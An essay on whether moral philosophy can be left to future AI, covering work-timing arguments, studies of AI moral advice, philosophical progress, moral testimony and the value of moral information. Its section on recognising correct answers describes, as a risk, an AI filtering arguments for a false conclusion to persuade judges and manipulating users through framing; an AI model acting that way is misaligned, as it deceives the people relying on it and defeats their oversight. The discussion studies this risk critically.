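Toby Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) examines the same choice for efforts to prevent human extinction and similarly permanent disasters. Ord's reason for working later is "nearsightedness", meaning that it is harder to see what to do about a danger when it is further off. Someone who spends a decade on AI safety may find that another risk was more serious, that she worked on the wrong part of AI, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved her problem anyway.

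Ord also gives reasons to work early:

- People who are heading in the wrong direction gain more from changing course the sooner they do it.
- Training, better organisation and political influence pay off for longer if people acquire them early.
- Some work produces more workers. Ord thinks an hour spent on recruiting people to a cause could produce a hundred hours of later work, although growing too fast can change a movement's values or make it collapse.
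- Some research has to go through many stages in order, and adding people at the end can't make up for a late start. Ord is least sure of this one, because the business examples he knows of involve a couple of years at most.

He finds it quite plausible that specific research done now has less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, partly because later researchers will have better tools. Work on growth or direction might be ten times as valuable now as later. These are guesses, and he says the question needs proper quantitative models.

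Moral philosophy includes both kinds of work. A detailed theory of how to weigh intense pleasures against long ones is specific research, and a philosopher who starts it now may be using concepts that later philosophers will discard. Discovering that a whole class of beings can suffer, and that everyone has been ignoring them, would redirect much other work. Bostrom's argument applies much better to the theory of pleasure than to this discovery. Training people to do moral philosophy well is also more like the early work Ord describes, as long as people will still need that skill once AI has it too.

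Ord recommended putting more effort into direction and capacity "over the next decade", and more into direct research in the decades after that. He relied on a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. That first decade ended in 2024, so by his own timetable effort should already be shifting towards direct research.

### Which problems can a superintelligence take over?

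In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) consider a broader version of the argument. They imagine AI taking over research and compressing a century of progress into about a decade. A sceptic might then say that only alignment, or making AI do what people intend, needs work today. The sceptic's reasoning is that if alignment fails, AI takes control and nothing else matters, and if it succeeds, AI can solve everything else.

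They accept this for some problems. If AI will soon transform the search for new drugs, searching by hand today makes a difference only until then. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which will probably come late. But for other problems, they give three kinds of reason not to wait.

Some problems arise before the AI that could solve them. For example, a small group might use moderately capable AI to seize a country. A later superintelligence couldn't restore the balance of power, because the same group would control it.

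Other problems have to be dealt with before they arise. Governments are setting rules on autonomous weapons now, and a treaty can take years to negotiate however clever its drafters are. Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future power to a 20% chance of all of it, but once one of them had won, it would have no reason to share.

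Finally, early work can change when AI advice becomes available, who gets it and what it is like. People can gather training data so that AI learns a useful skill sooner, or write out well-defined questions for an AI to work on. MacAskill and Moorhouse think getting this help a few months earlier could be enormously useful when progress is very fast.

Their examples also separate moral theory from moral decisions. They list ethics among the subjects people know they don't fully understand, including population ethics, the study of how to compare futures with different numbers of people. They expect breakthroughs could overturn how we think about many other problems, which favours leaving the theory to AI. But developers already have to decide what an AI should do when honesty conflicts with avoiding harm, or when a president gives it an order that may be unconstitutional. Those decisions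 come before superintelligence and influence the advice it will give.

People can sometimes postpone a decision as well as the moral question behind it. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System for the time being, so that people can use superintelligence to think about how to share out the stars. Their reason for delay differs from Kennedy's and Heller's, because the probe would be ready but its owners would not yet know what they should do with it.

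### Do people prefer an AI's moral advice?

Bostrom's expectation would be easier to accept if AI were already good at moral reasoning and getting better quickly. In several experiments, people compared an AI's moral judgements with those of humans, and the AI usually did well.

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked 299 American adults to rate moral evaluations without telling them who had written each one. The participants rated evaluations by OpenAI's GPT-4 above the human ones in almost every respect. However, undergraduates had written the human evaluations, and a published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the result to style.

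Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, set a harder test by comparing GPT-4o's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes The Ethicist column in the *New York Times*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* reports that 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. The raters judged GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, but not significantly more nuanced. Dillion and colleagues claimed in the preprint, quoted by Scientific American, that language models had "in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning". The published title refers only to perceived expertise, which is what they measured.

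Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, also compared GPT-4 with Appiah, on 20 dilemmas that the newspaper published after the model's release. They gave the model one of his replies to imitate, which should reduce differences in style, and added MBA students and a panel of clergy and academics to the usual online volunteers. When people saw both answers without their sources, these were the results:

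| Raters | Share of choices that favoured the AI's advice |
|---|---|
| Online volunteers | 59.6% |
| Clergy and academics | 55.5% |
| MBA students | 51.3% |
| All | 57% |

The results were statistically significant only for the volunteers and for all participants combined. Just 11 clergy and academics made these choices, too few to tell which source such people prefer. People who rated single answers on a seven-point scale found the two sources about equally useful.

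These studies measure what readers find persuasive or useful, and readers can prefer the wrong answer. Readers in a slave-owning society would probably have rated advice highly even if it assumed slavery was acceptable. For the same reason, an AI that discovered a better moral theory might score worse than GPT-4 because its advice would seem strange. The studies show that AI can write moral advice that people welcome, but that is poor evidence that AI can correct people's moral mistakes, which Bostrom's argument depends on.

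### Is the reasoning any good?

Researchers can find some errors in AI's moral judgements without knowing the right answer, because a good reasoner shouldn't change its verdict for no reason. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes experiments in which language models favoured inaction even more strongly than people do. The models also had a bias between answering "yes" and "no" that people didn't show, so the wording of a question could affect the advice. Other researchers found that adding irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases.

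A newer model's moral advice can change without getting better. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that one version of ChatGPT gave more utilitarian advice on two famous moral dilemmas than the version before it. Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. One suggested explanation is that a more logical model can handle sums of well-being more easily than people's rights. If so, the advice changed because of what the model can calculate, which may not be what matters morally.

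Another approach is to mark the reasoning instead of the verdict. *MoReBench* (Chiu et al., 2025) collected 1,000 moral scenarios, each with a checklist of points that experts thought a good answer should include or avoid. A model's results in maths, coding and science did not predict how well it did on these checklists. This weakens the case for expecting rapid progress in those subjects to bring progress in ethics.

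Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think this test underrates the models, because the philosophers wrote checklists while the models wrote essays. They asked models to write checklists too, for 100 of the scenarios, and another AI judged how many of the philosophers' points they contained:

| Models | Philosophers' points in the model's checklist | In its essay |
|---|---|---|
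| Three leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 83.6–89.0% | 68.2–71.9% |
| Four small models | 81.2–86.2% | 53.5–58.4% |

The models clearly know most of the considerations that philosophers think relevant. Across 11 models and 100 scenarios, they also raised over twice as many points that the philosophers missed as vice versa. But the small models did almost as well as the leading ones on checklists, so the exercise can't measure the kind of improvement that would make waiting worthwhile. The gap was wider on the essays, about 15 points on average, perhaps because an essay writer has to choose what matters and fit it together. Zhu and Lazar agree that listing considerations is different from organising them into a good answer.

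The scores also depend heavily on the marking. Zhu and Lazar judged that 44% of the human checklists broke MoReBench's rule that items should be general. Rewriting those checklists raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points, more than the difference in scores between the leading and small models' essays.

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2025) tests whether models can recognise a good argument. It focuses on "conceptual questions", which have no answer to check against and no agreed method, but on which people can make progress by arguing. Philosophers may never agree about utilitarianism, but they can often agree on whether a particular objection to it is relevant. The dataset contains 951 critiques of short philosophical texts, with human ratings of how strong, central, correct and clear each critique is.

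One of the texts is an argument that is supposed to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of her beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because reporting someone's moral belief is not the same as endorsing it. A better critique attacks the premise that all her beliefs are true. Three human raters scored the strength of the mistaken critique at 0, 0 and 0.1 out of 1, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. Cooper and colleagues consider this a fairly typical failure, in which the model reaches a conclusion without much thought.

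More capable models generally judged the critiques better, which is evidence for Bostrom's expectation. But letting a model reason at length before answering usually didn't help, whereas it has brought large gains in maths and coding, where a program can check the result. If that pattern lasts, faster computing will improve moral philosophy less than it improves mathematics. It may not last, since the models are already more than a year old. The ratings also have weaknesses, since Cooper rated almost every critique and was often the only rater. And because the weak critiques are often AI-written, a model might score well by recognising the style.

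These projects suggest that philosophers who leave moral questions to future AI may still need to help build an AI that can answer them. AI companies will go on improving their products whether or not moral philosophers do any work. But the researchers who test moral reasoning rely on philosophers to write the checklists and rate the arguments, and Zhu and Lazar think that better moral answers will require philosophically rigorous training methods. Moral skill may then be more like Starshot's sail than its lasers, something that won't improve much unless the people who want it help to develop it.

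### Questions that nobody is waiting to act on

The case for deferral is strongest for questions like those in infinite ethics, the study of how to compare worlds that contain infinitely many people. Hardly anyone will act differently in the next ten years because of the answers. The work doesn't depend on evidence that might disappear in the meantime, and anything philosophers write now will still be available to an AI. Part of the work is mathematical, such as finding out which principles contradict each other, and AI is likely to be much better at this than at judging which principle to give up.

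Abstract moral questions can affect decisions today. Whether it is good to create additional happy people is a standard problem in population ethics, but the answer influences how much a government should spend on preventing extinction. A question can wait if its answer would not change what people do before better AI arrives. Even some questions about very practical subjects can wait. For instance, philosophers disagree about what makes torture wrong, but a parliament can ban torture without settling that.

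Bostrom also advises working on problems where extra effort makes a difference. When able people have failed to settle a question for centuries, one more philosopher is unlikely to settle it in the decade or two before AI might. If the question has no answer, AI won't find one either, but a philosopher who left it alone could spend those years on something else.

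## Can a moral answer be checked and handed over like a computed one?

When Bernard Fabrot began work on Rivest's puzzle, he knew that it needed about 80 trillion squarings. Rivest could check the answer with his shortcut, and the answer would have been just as good if someone else's computer had produced it. By contrast, nobody knows how much more thinking it would take to settle whether it is wrong to eat meat, or how to recognise the right answer. A person who takes the answer from a machine may also lack something that she would have gained by working it out.

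### How much work is left?

Chalmers (2014), in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, argues that philosophers have converged on true answers to their big questions much less than scientists have. By convergence he means a rise in agreement over time, measured on the questions that people thought important at the start. His main evidence comes from 2009, when he and David Bourget sent 30 questions to about 2,000 philosophers, of whom just under half replied. On 23 of the 30, no answer had as much as 60% support. These are the results for four of the questions about morality:

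| Question | Most popular answer | Rival answers | Other replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes acts right? | Duties (deontology), 26% | Consequences, 24%; good character, 18% | 32% |
| Are there objective moral facts? | Yes, 56% | No, 28% | 16% |
| Can moral judgements be true or false? | Yes, 66% | No, 17% | 17% |
| Should you divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five? | Yes, 68% | No, 8% | 24% |

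Philosophers agree far more about whether to divert the trolley than about which moral theory explains the choice. Only 24% think that consequences determine whether an act is right, so most who would divert the trolley must hold some other theory or none. An AI might therefore give widely acceptable advice on particular cases long before anyone settles which theory is correct.

*The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, by Bourget and Chalmers, asked 1,785 philosophers 100 questions and tracked how views had changed since 2009. A single survey can't show convergence, and eleven years is a short time for questions that have been open for centuries, so Chalmers would like to have results from 1809 and 1909 as well. For a longer comparison, he uses the 23 problems that David Hilbert set for mathematicians in 1900. Mathematicians have clearly solved about ten of them and partly solved seven, while none of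 the problems in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912) has led to general agreement. Philosophy's record is equally consistent with work that needs another 50 years and work that can never be finished.

Even so, a planner who can't size the job can say something about when to start. Suppose that a moral question needs nothing except thinking, and that the speed at which AI can do the thinking doubles every year. The formulas for a computation then give these dates:

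| Work left, in years at today's speed | Best wait (years) | Finish (years from now) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.1 | 7.6 |
| 1,000 | 9.4 | 10.9 |
| 10,000 | 12.8 | 14.2 |

Misjudging the size of the job by a factor of 100 moves the finish date by less than seven years, because the best length of wait depends only on the logarithm of the size. A rough estimate is therefore enough, as long as the work is finite and limited by speed.

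Chalmers gives a reason to doubt that philosophers are limited by speed. Their arguments nearly always contain a premise that an opponent can reject without much difficulty. For example, someone might argue that it is wrong to cause great suffering for a small pleasure, that eating meat does this, and therefore that eating meat is wrong. An opponent can reply that animal suffering matters much less than human suffering, or that one shopper's choices make no difference to any animal. Either reply is easier to defend than the denial of a mathematical axiom.

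Philosophical argument usually leads to what Chalmers calls "sophisticated disagreement". Each side drops the crude versions of its view and learns what it has to accept to keep the rest. An AI that argued a thousand times as fast might only refine both sides a thousand times as fast. Over the past century or so, philosophers have borrowed methods from formal logic, linguistics, neuroscience and experimental psychology, but Chalmers finds no recent convergence on the big questions from any of them.

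AI may also be unable to speed up some of what moral change requires, much as faster coding doesn't shorten a researcher's thinking. Chalmers mentions whether all people are equal as a question on which philosophers may have converged, and notes that their agreement reflects agreement in society more generally. If moral views change mostly as people get used to living differently, finding the right argument sooner may speed up the change very little.

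One reply is that philosophy is more like science than it looks. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026), a LessWrong post, describes the Oxford logician's view that philosophy advances through small contributions from thousands of researchers. If so, an AI that can automate science should be able to automate philosophy too, with many copies working on different parts of a question at once. The post's author leans towards the opposite view, held by Wei Dai, a computer engineer who began writing about AI safety and the nature of philosophy before most people in the field. Dai points out that people understand how science works much better than how philosophy works, so it would be suspicious if the same AI methods suited both.

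A more promising reply is that the big questions may be too hard for people. Peter van Inwagen reasons that humans can't be far above the level of intelligence needed to answer them, or they would have made more progress. It would also be a coincidence if humans were exactly at that level, so they are probably below it. Chalmers doubts this, because humans seem to be only just clever enough for science and mathematics, yet have done very well at both. He thinks the matter is open, and that if van Inwagen is right, a more intelligent artificial being might still find the answers.

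Van Inwagen's view would change the calculation, because if people can never finish the job, starting now doesn't bring the finish any closer, and they lose no time by waiting for a better thinker. But the planner couldn't use a growth rate for speed to decide how long to wait, since a faster copy of a mind that can't answer the question can't answer it either. The planner would be waiting for a jump in ability, without knowing when it would come.

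There may also be no answer to find. Chalmers has some sympathy with the view that there are no objective moral truths. If that view is right, no amount of thinking would lead everyone to the same answer, and people would still have to make moral choices, such as what to eat.

### How would anyone recognise a correct answer?

Other mathematicians can check a proof line by line, even if none of them could have found it. Dai (2019), in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, calls philosophy the opposite of mathematics in this respect. A proof, perhaps with a few corrections, will end a mathematical debate, but there may be no number of rounds of argument that would end every philosophical debate.

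He compares philosophy to a theoretical computer, described by Jürgen Schmidhuber, that can change its earlier output. The computer counts as solving a problem if it eventually gives the correct answer and never changes it. Someone watching can't tell whether the current answer is the last one. Suppose an AI concludes after a week that eating meat is wrong, after a month that it is fine if the animals lived well, and after a year that it is wrong after all. It might then keep that answer for 50 years, and nobody would know whether another argument would change it.

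The wait calculation compares finish times, so it can't be used on a job with no recognisable finish. A planner can instead pick the date by which somebody has to act and try to have the best available answer by then. This replaces a fixed goal with a fixed deadline, but the planner still has to say which of two answers is better.

People might test an AI on moral questions they can already answer before trusting it with harder ones, but choosing the test questions takes moral judgement. Suppose one AI gives a lot of weight to people's reactions to particular cases, and another favours simple principles and discards any reactions that don't fit. They could well disagree about whether eating meat is wrong. A philosopher will give better marks to the AI whose method she already shares, and will then get moral advice that suits that method.

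Philosophers don't agree on a method that could settle this. Many use reflective equilibrium, adjusting principles and reactions to each other until they fit. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (Carlsmith, 2026) describes this method as typical, and a reader replied that building it into an AI's idea of good philosophy could be a philosophical mistake.

Dai divides philosophical reasoning into three parts: proposing arguments, evaluating them, and learning from this in ways that change how one does both in future. An AI could learn to evaluate arguments from ratings like those Cooper and colleagues collected, then search for the arguments with the highest scores. Dai thinks this might work, but he sees no way to be confident of it without the other two parts. An AI would have few examples from which to learn to propose new ideas, and nobody can observe how a philosopher's outlook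 changes as she works.

One of Dai's readers suggested checking for agreement instead. Researchers would build better and better models of philosophical reasoning, and compare them with each other and with careful human reasoning. If the models kept agreeing as they improved, that would be some evidence that their answers were good. Dai replied that all the models might fail on a class of problems that nobody had tested because nobody knew it existed. Agreement is also weaker evidence when the models were trained on the same books.

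Despite these serious difficulties, people can often judge an argument without knowing the answer to the question. Chalmers says philosophers often agree that an argument is good even when they disagree about whether it succeeds in the end. And some philosophical results are hard to find but easy to check. For a long time many philosophers thought that knowledge was justified true belief. Then Edmund Gettier described people whose justified beliefs were true only by luck, and almost everyone could see that these people didn't have knowledge.

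When Chalmers asked philosophers for arguments that nearly everyone accepts, the suggestions included a moral argument against simple forms of utilitarianism. If only total well-being mattered, a surgeon could be right to cut up one healthy person against his will and use the organs to save several others. Utilitarians have answered with more complicated versions of their theory, so the argument doesn't settle whether utilitarianism is true. But it rules out the simple forms, and a person can see why without a theory of ethics.

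Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, similarly argues that people can evaluate some philosophical reasoning that they could never have produced, and he wants AI developers to use this ability. He also thinks the judgement needed is fairly modest. People have to take the next few steps well, but they don't first have to solve every philosophical problem or even know how they would. They get philosophical questions wrong all the time and usually have a chance to correct themselves.

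This is a good reply as long as the AI isn't trying to get its arguments accepted. Suppose a philosopher is fooled by only one bad argument in a hundred, which makes her an excellent judge of the arguments colleagues send her. Now suppose an AI drafts a thousand arguments for a false conclusion and shows her only those it predicts she will accept. She sees about ten, and all of them convince her. Dai made the general objection in a comment on Carlsmith's essay, writing that human evaluations don't seem safe under "superhuman optimization power".

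If developers reward an AI whenever human judges approve of its philosophy, they reward persuasive mistakes along with good reasoning. The AI could then deceive people without intending to. *Can AI make advancements in moral philosophy by writing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns for this reason against training AI to be better at philosophy. The worry would be smaller in a subject where people eventually discovered the mistakes.

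Asking people to decide doesn't always help either. Carlsmith imagines an AI that can predict that a person will give one answer if it explains a problem in one style, and the opposite answer if it uses another style. It can't ask the person which explanation to give without choosing how to ask. He considers this urgent because advanced AIs will be in a position to manipulate the people using them to study these questions.

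People can check some moral reasoning, but their checks are least reliable where the AI is much better at it than they are, which is also where they have most to gain from its help. A sensible user would trust a counterexample she can see for herself more than a long argument that merely seems convincing.

### Is it enough to be told?

Suppose the AI does have the right answer. *In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) repeats an example from Hills. Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat but has recently realised that it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking about them further, she asks a friend she knows to be reliable. The friend says eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes it. An AI with a good record could take the friend's place in this example.

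This is moral deference, and many philosophers think something is wrong with it. Hills (2009) argues in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* that adults who can think about moral questions have strong reasons to do so, and that "refusing to do so is unacceptable". On this view, Eleanor lacks moral understanding, a set of abilities that includes giving and following moral explanations and drawing new conclusions from them.

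Eleanor notices the lack as soon as the circumstances change. She doesn't know whether the answer covers oysters, which may feel nothing, or meat grown from cells, or a deer that a car has killed. If she knew the objection was to the suffering of farm animals, she could work out most of these cases herself. Instead, she has to go back to the AI each time. *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* quotes Hills, who says that a virtuous person is her own moral compass, while someone like Eleanor only has access to one.

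According to *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, Hills and Sarah McGrath both argued in 2009 that deference also prevents an action from having moral worth. Eleanor does the right thing when she gives up meat, but she does it because a reliable source told her to, not because of what makes eating meat wrong.

McGrath has also asked why moral deference seems odd, when people readily take an expert's word about geography. If there are deep and unobvious moral facts, we would expect some people to be better at finding them, and taking their word should seem just as normal. Because it doesn't, some philosophers conclude that there are no such facts. If they are right, there is no point in waiting for AI to discover them.

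Sliwa thinks the oddness of taking moral advice comes from the examples. In one, a man sees a child drowning in a lake and telephones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his new suit to save her. The trouble is that he needed to ask, not that he trusted his friend's answer. In ordinary life, people often take moral advice and nobody minds. A couple planning a wedding might ask a friend whether it would be fair to request more money from the richer set of parents. They have good reason to ask, because they stand to gain and don't trust their own judgement. Advisers may also be better at telling fair from unfair, just as an experienced doctor is better at reading X-rays.

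Eleanor's case then seems odd because the morality of eating meat is controversial, and it's hard to see why her friend should know better. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Moral Testimony* (2014) gives much the same explanation. A man might sensibly defer to a woman about whether a remark was sexist, because she has had more experience of sexism, but he can work out whether to eat meat as well as his friend can.

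If this is right, it wouldn't be odd to defer to an AI that really was a better moral judge. But Eleanor would need good reason to believe that it was, and she can't get that from its answers to questions she can't judge. She might trust it more on fairness between siblings, where she can compare its advice with what happened in her own family, than on the value of creating new people. The case for deference is strongest for everyday questions, where advice is easiest to check.

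An adviser can also explain its answer. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that a speaker and a listener who work together can pass on understanding as well as belief. Eleanor could ask the AI for its reasons, raise objections and see how the answer applies to oysters. If she ends up able to apply the reasons herself, she is learning from the AI rather than deferring to it, and Hills's objection would be much weaker. The blog post *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013) adds that even relying on testimony without an explanation may be merely less than ideal. Eleanor wouldn't understand any more by ignoring a reliable source, and she can give up meat today and think about the reasons later.

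David Enoch's *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) extends the argument by considering who bears the risk. Suppose Eleanor gets 60 out of 100 hard moral decisions right by herself, and would get 90 right by following the AI. If she insists on deciding alone, she makes 30 extra mistakes, and other people or animals suffer from many of them. It seems self-indulgent to let them suffer for the sake of her moral education.

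I find this persuasive for a single decision when the adviser's record is well established.

The sum leaves out a drawback that builds up over many decisions. Someone who understands moral reasons can notice when an adviser starts to go wrong. If Eleanor follows the AI for years without asking why, and an update makes its advice worse, she will find it hard to notice.

Carlsmith raises a different doubt about whether the source matters. He suspects that there may be no single correct way to extend people's existing moral views to a question such as whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. People might still want their views extended in a way they recognise as their own. If so, two equally capable AIs could reach different conclusions without either making a mistake, and it would matter a great deal which one people asked. With Rivest's puzzle, any two machines that make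 no mistakes will reach the same answer.

### Deciding for other people

So far Eleanor has decided only what she will eat. Now suppose she runs the canteens for a city's schools and wants to stop serving meat. Even if she is right that eating meat is wrong, and understands why after long talks with the AI, that doesn't give her the authority to decide for every family in the city. She still needs the approval of the parents or of the council they elected, just as a doctor who knows the best treatment needs the patient's consent.

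Authority doesn't require understanding. A council can lawfully ban meat from schools on an AI's advice even if few of its members could defend the ban. But parents will ask for reasons, and "the AI is usually right" gives them nothing to assess or dispute. If the council expects them to accept the decision, someone must be able to explain it in terms they can follow.

This limits how quickly people can use an AI's moral work. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) observes that philosophers distrust expert testimony on philosophical questions, yet divide big questions into small technical ones as if they relied on each other's findings. If they accepted nothing on trust, each would have to work through the whole argument herself. Suppose an AI writes a 10,000-page treatise on the ethics of eating animals. However fast the AI wrote it, a careful reader who manages 20 pages an hour would need 500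 hours, or about three months of full-time work, to read it once.

### Which moral work could people hand over?

The best candidates are tasks whose results people can check and then use without having done the work themselves:

| Task | How people can check the result | Can it wait for better AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping the literature | Compare a sample with the original texts | Yes |
| Testing principles for consistency | Check the proof | Yes |
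| Searching for counterexamples | Consider each case | Mostly |
| Choosing between principles | Only by more argument | Only in part |
| Learning to judge moral arguments | By practice on cases | No |

Mapping the literature on a question means finding the published arguments and recording which ones answer which. A philosopher can spot invented or distorted entries in an AI's map by looking up a few dozen. Omissions are harder to notice, but she can list 20 relevant papers she already knows and see how many the AI found. Leading models are already good at listing the considerations that bear on a moral question, so she may not have to wait long for one that can map the literature.

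Consistency checks are closer still to computation. Consider a simplified version of a puzzle from the philosopher Derek Parfit, with three principles that many people find attractive:

1. Adding people whose lives are worth living, without affecting anyone else, leaves the world at least as good as before.
2. If two worlds have the same number of people, the one with more total well-being, shared equally, is better.
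3. A world of very happy people is better than a much larger one in which everyone's life is barely worth living.

Start with a billion people whose well-being is 100 each. Add 999 billion people at 1 each, which by the first principle is at least as good. The total is now 1,099 billion. Next, give everyone 1.1, which raises the total to 1,100 billion and makes the shares equal, so by the second principle the world is better again. The result is a vast population whose lives are barely worth living, and it is better than the world of very happy people, which contradicts the third principle. (The proof also assumes that if one world is better than a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is better than the third.)

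Anyone can check this with a calculator, whether Parfit or a machine thought of it. The Effective Altruism Forum post on AI and moral philosophy describes proofs as one of the few areas where AI help looks promising, and suggests that existing models might already produce a good new one with some extra effort. An AI could also lay out the drawbacks of giving up each of the three principles, but people would have to follow the reasons for choosing one before they could defend that choice to anyone else.

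Counterexamples fall between the moral answers that are easy to check and those that are hard to check. It takes only a minute to consider the case of a surgeon who could kill one patient and use the organs to save five others. But people's reactions to stranger cases are less reliable, and an AI could word a case to produce a particular reaction. A philosopher can guard against this by rewriting the case in her own words and asking for reactions from colleagues who haven't seen the AI's version.

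She can do that only if she has already learned to tell relevant details from distracting ones. This takes years of practice, and people will need the skill from the first day they ask an AI for moral advice they can't look up.

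## What is lost while moral questions wait?

Another twenty years without a theory of infinite worlds will harm hardly anyone, but other moral questions affect decisions people make now. When a foundation gives away $10 million a year, every grant depends on some view of how much animals matter compared with people, or people alive today compared with those born later. The foundation has to make its grants whether or not anyone has settled these questions. The wait calculation compares only the dates on which an answer would arrive, so it leaves out everything people do before then.

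### What is a moral answer worth?

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, put a value on moral information, meaning anything that ought to change how likely someone thinks rival moral views are. It could be an argument, an intuition or an experience. Their method is the one a business uses to decide what a forecast is worth. An ice-cream seller can rent a stall at the beach for $10. He will take $50 there if it is sunny and nothing if it rains. With an even chance of rain he should rent the stall, for an average profit of $15. A perfect forecast is worth $5 to him, because half the time it saves him the $10 rent, and half the time he does what he was going to do anyway. In simple cases like this:

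value of information = chance that it changes the choice × gain if it does

By this measure, an answer that couldn't change what anyone does is worth nothing, however profound it is.

The main example is the head of a foundation with $10 million to give. Spending it on malaria nets would add 100,000 years of healthy human life. Spending it on campaigns against cages would let 380 million hens live cage-free for about a year each. She is 99% sure that a hen's cage-free year has no moral value, but sees a 1% chance that it is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year. If it is, the campaigns are worth 3.8 million healthy human years. Averaged over both possibilities, they are worth 38,000, which is less than the 100,000 from nets, so she should buy nets.

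A perfect answer has a 1% chance of changing her mind, which would gain 3.7 million healthy years. The answer is therefore worth 37,000 healthy years on average, which would cost $3.7 million to gain with nets. If she had to pay for the answer out of a fixed budget, she should be willing to spend up to 27% of it.

Philosophy doesn't provide perfect answers, and the value falls quickly as they become less reliable:

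| Chance that the majority of philosophers is right | Most she should pay to learn their view |
|---|---|
| 100% | $3.7 million |
| 90% | $2.3 million |
| 75% | $0.3 million |
| 70% | Nothing |

The campaigns become the better choice only if she thinks there is at least a 2.6% chance that the hens matter. If the philosophers' verdict were 70% reliable, a verdict in the hens' favour would raise her estimate from 1% to just 2.3%, so she would buy nets whatever they concluded. By the same formula, the verdict's value falls to zero when its reliability drops to about 73%.

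This threshold matters for deferral because, if philosophers are below it today and AI will one day be above it, studying the question now is worth nothing to her, even though the question is important. A reliability of 90% looks generous given how divided philosophers are about what makes acts right. They agree more on some narrower questions, though. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord point out that philosophers are much more likely than the public to think eating factory-farmed meat is wrong.

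They suggest that people estimate the value of further study from how often past study changed their minds and how much difference each change made. Christian Tarsney, another philosopher, objected that someone who keeps changing her mind may have been overconfident each time. They accept that this happens, but reply that overconfidence also stops people from changing their minds when they should.

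### A study now or a better tool later

Now consider a foundation that spends $10 million every year. Two years of study have a 10% chance of showing that another use of the money does twice as much good. A better research tool will arrive in year 5 and need about five weeks to answer the question, so the foundation will know by year 5.1 even if it does nothing until then. (All of these numbers are invented.)

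Starting now brings the answer forward to year 2, which could improve 3.1 years of grants:

value of starting now = 10% × $10 million a year × 3.1 years = $3.1 million

The study is worth doing if it costs less than that. It doesn't improve grants made after year 5.1, because the foundation would have the answer by then anyway.

The result depends heavily on the chance of a change and on when the tool's answer arrives:

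| Chance that the study changes the grants | Tool answers in year 3.1 | Year 5.1 | Year 10.1 | Year 20.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.11 million | $0.31 million | $0.81 million | $1.81 million |
| 10% | $1.1 million | $3.1 million | $8.1 million | $18.1 million |
| 30% | $3.3 million | $9.3 million | $24.3 million | $54.3 million |

If the study costs $2 million and has a 10% chance of changing the grants, the foundation should start it unless it expects the tool's answer before year 4. The size of the improvement matters just as much. If the other use did ten times as much good instead of twice as much, the $3.1 million would become $27.9 million.

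Uncertainty about when the tool will arrive slightly favours starting the study now, because an early arrival can at worst make the study redundant, while a late one could leave the foundation without an answer for 15 years or more if it waits. If the tool arrives at random, after five years on average, starting now is worth $3.4 million.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord conclude that moral research is among the most important priorities of our time. They estimate that the world spends less than 0.05% of its output on working out what people ought to do, and argue that a better moral view multiplies the value of everything a society does afterwards. But they compare doing this research with doing none. If AI would reach the same view a few years later, research now would improve only the decisions made in between. The case for starting now is then much weaker, unless some of those decisions are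 permanent or the harm done in the meantime is very large.

### Harm that nobody has noticed

Williams (2015) argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* that the harm is probably very large. He defines a moral catastrophe as serious wrongdoing on a large scale, for which many members of a society share responsibility. His rough standard is a million victims a year, each suffering something closer to death or slavery than to an insult.

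He gives two arguments that such a catastrophe is happening now. The first is that almost every past society did terrible things that its members thought acceptable. The Romans considered themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, yet they kept slaves and crucified people. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the present generation were the first to get everything right.

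The second argument is that a society can go wrong in many ways. It may be mistaken about animals, prisons, foreign poverty, future generations or something nobody has thought of. If someone is 95% confident about each of 15 independent issues, the chance that she is right about all of them is only 46%. The issues may not be independent, since a person who weighs suffering correctly will probably be right about several of them at once. That would make being right about all 15 more likely, but still far from certain.

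If Williams is right, delay does a lot of harm. A research programme with one chance in a thousand of ending such a wrong five years sooner than AI would have done would spare 5,000 victims on average, which would justify a large budget. But the chance that research will put things right is lower than the 54% chance that something is badly wrong. Williams deliberately doesn't say which practice is the catastrophe, and a programme could study the wrong one and spare no victims.

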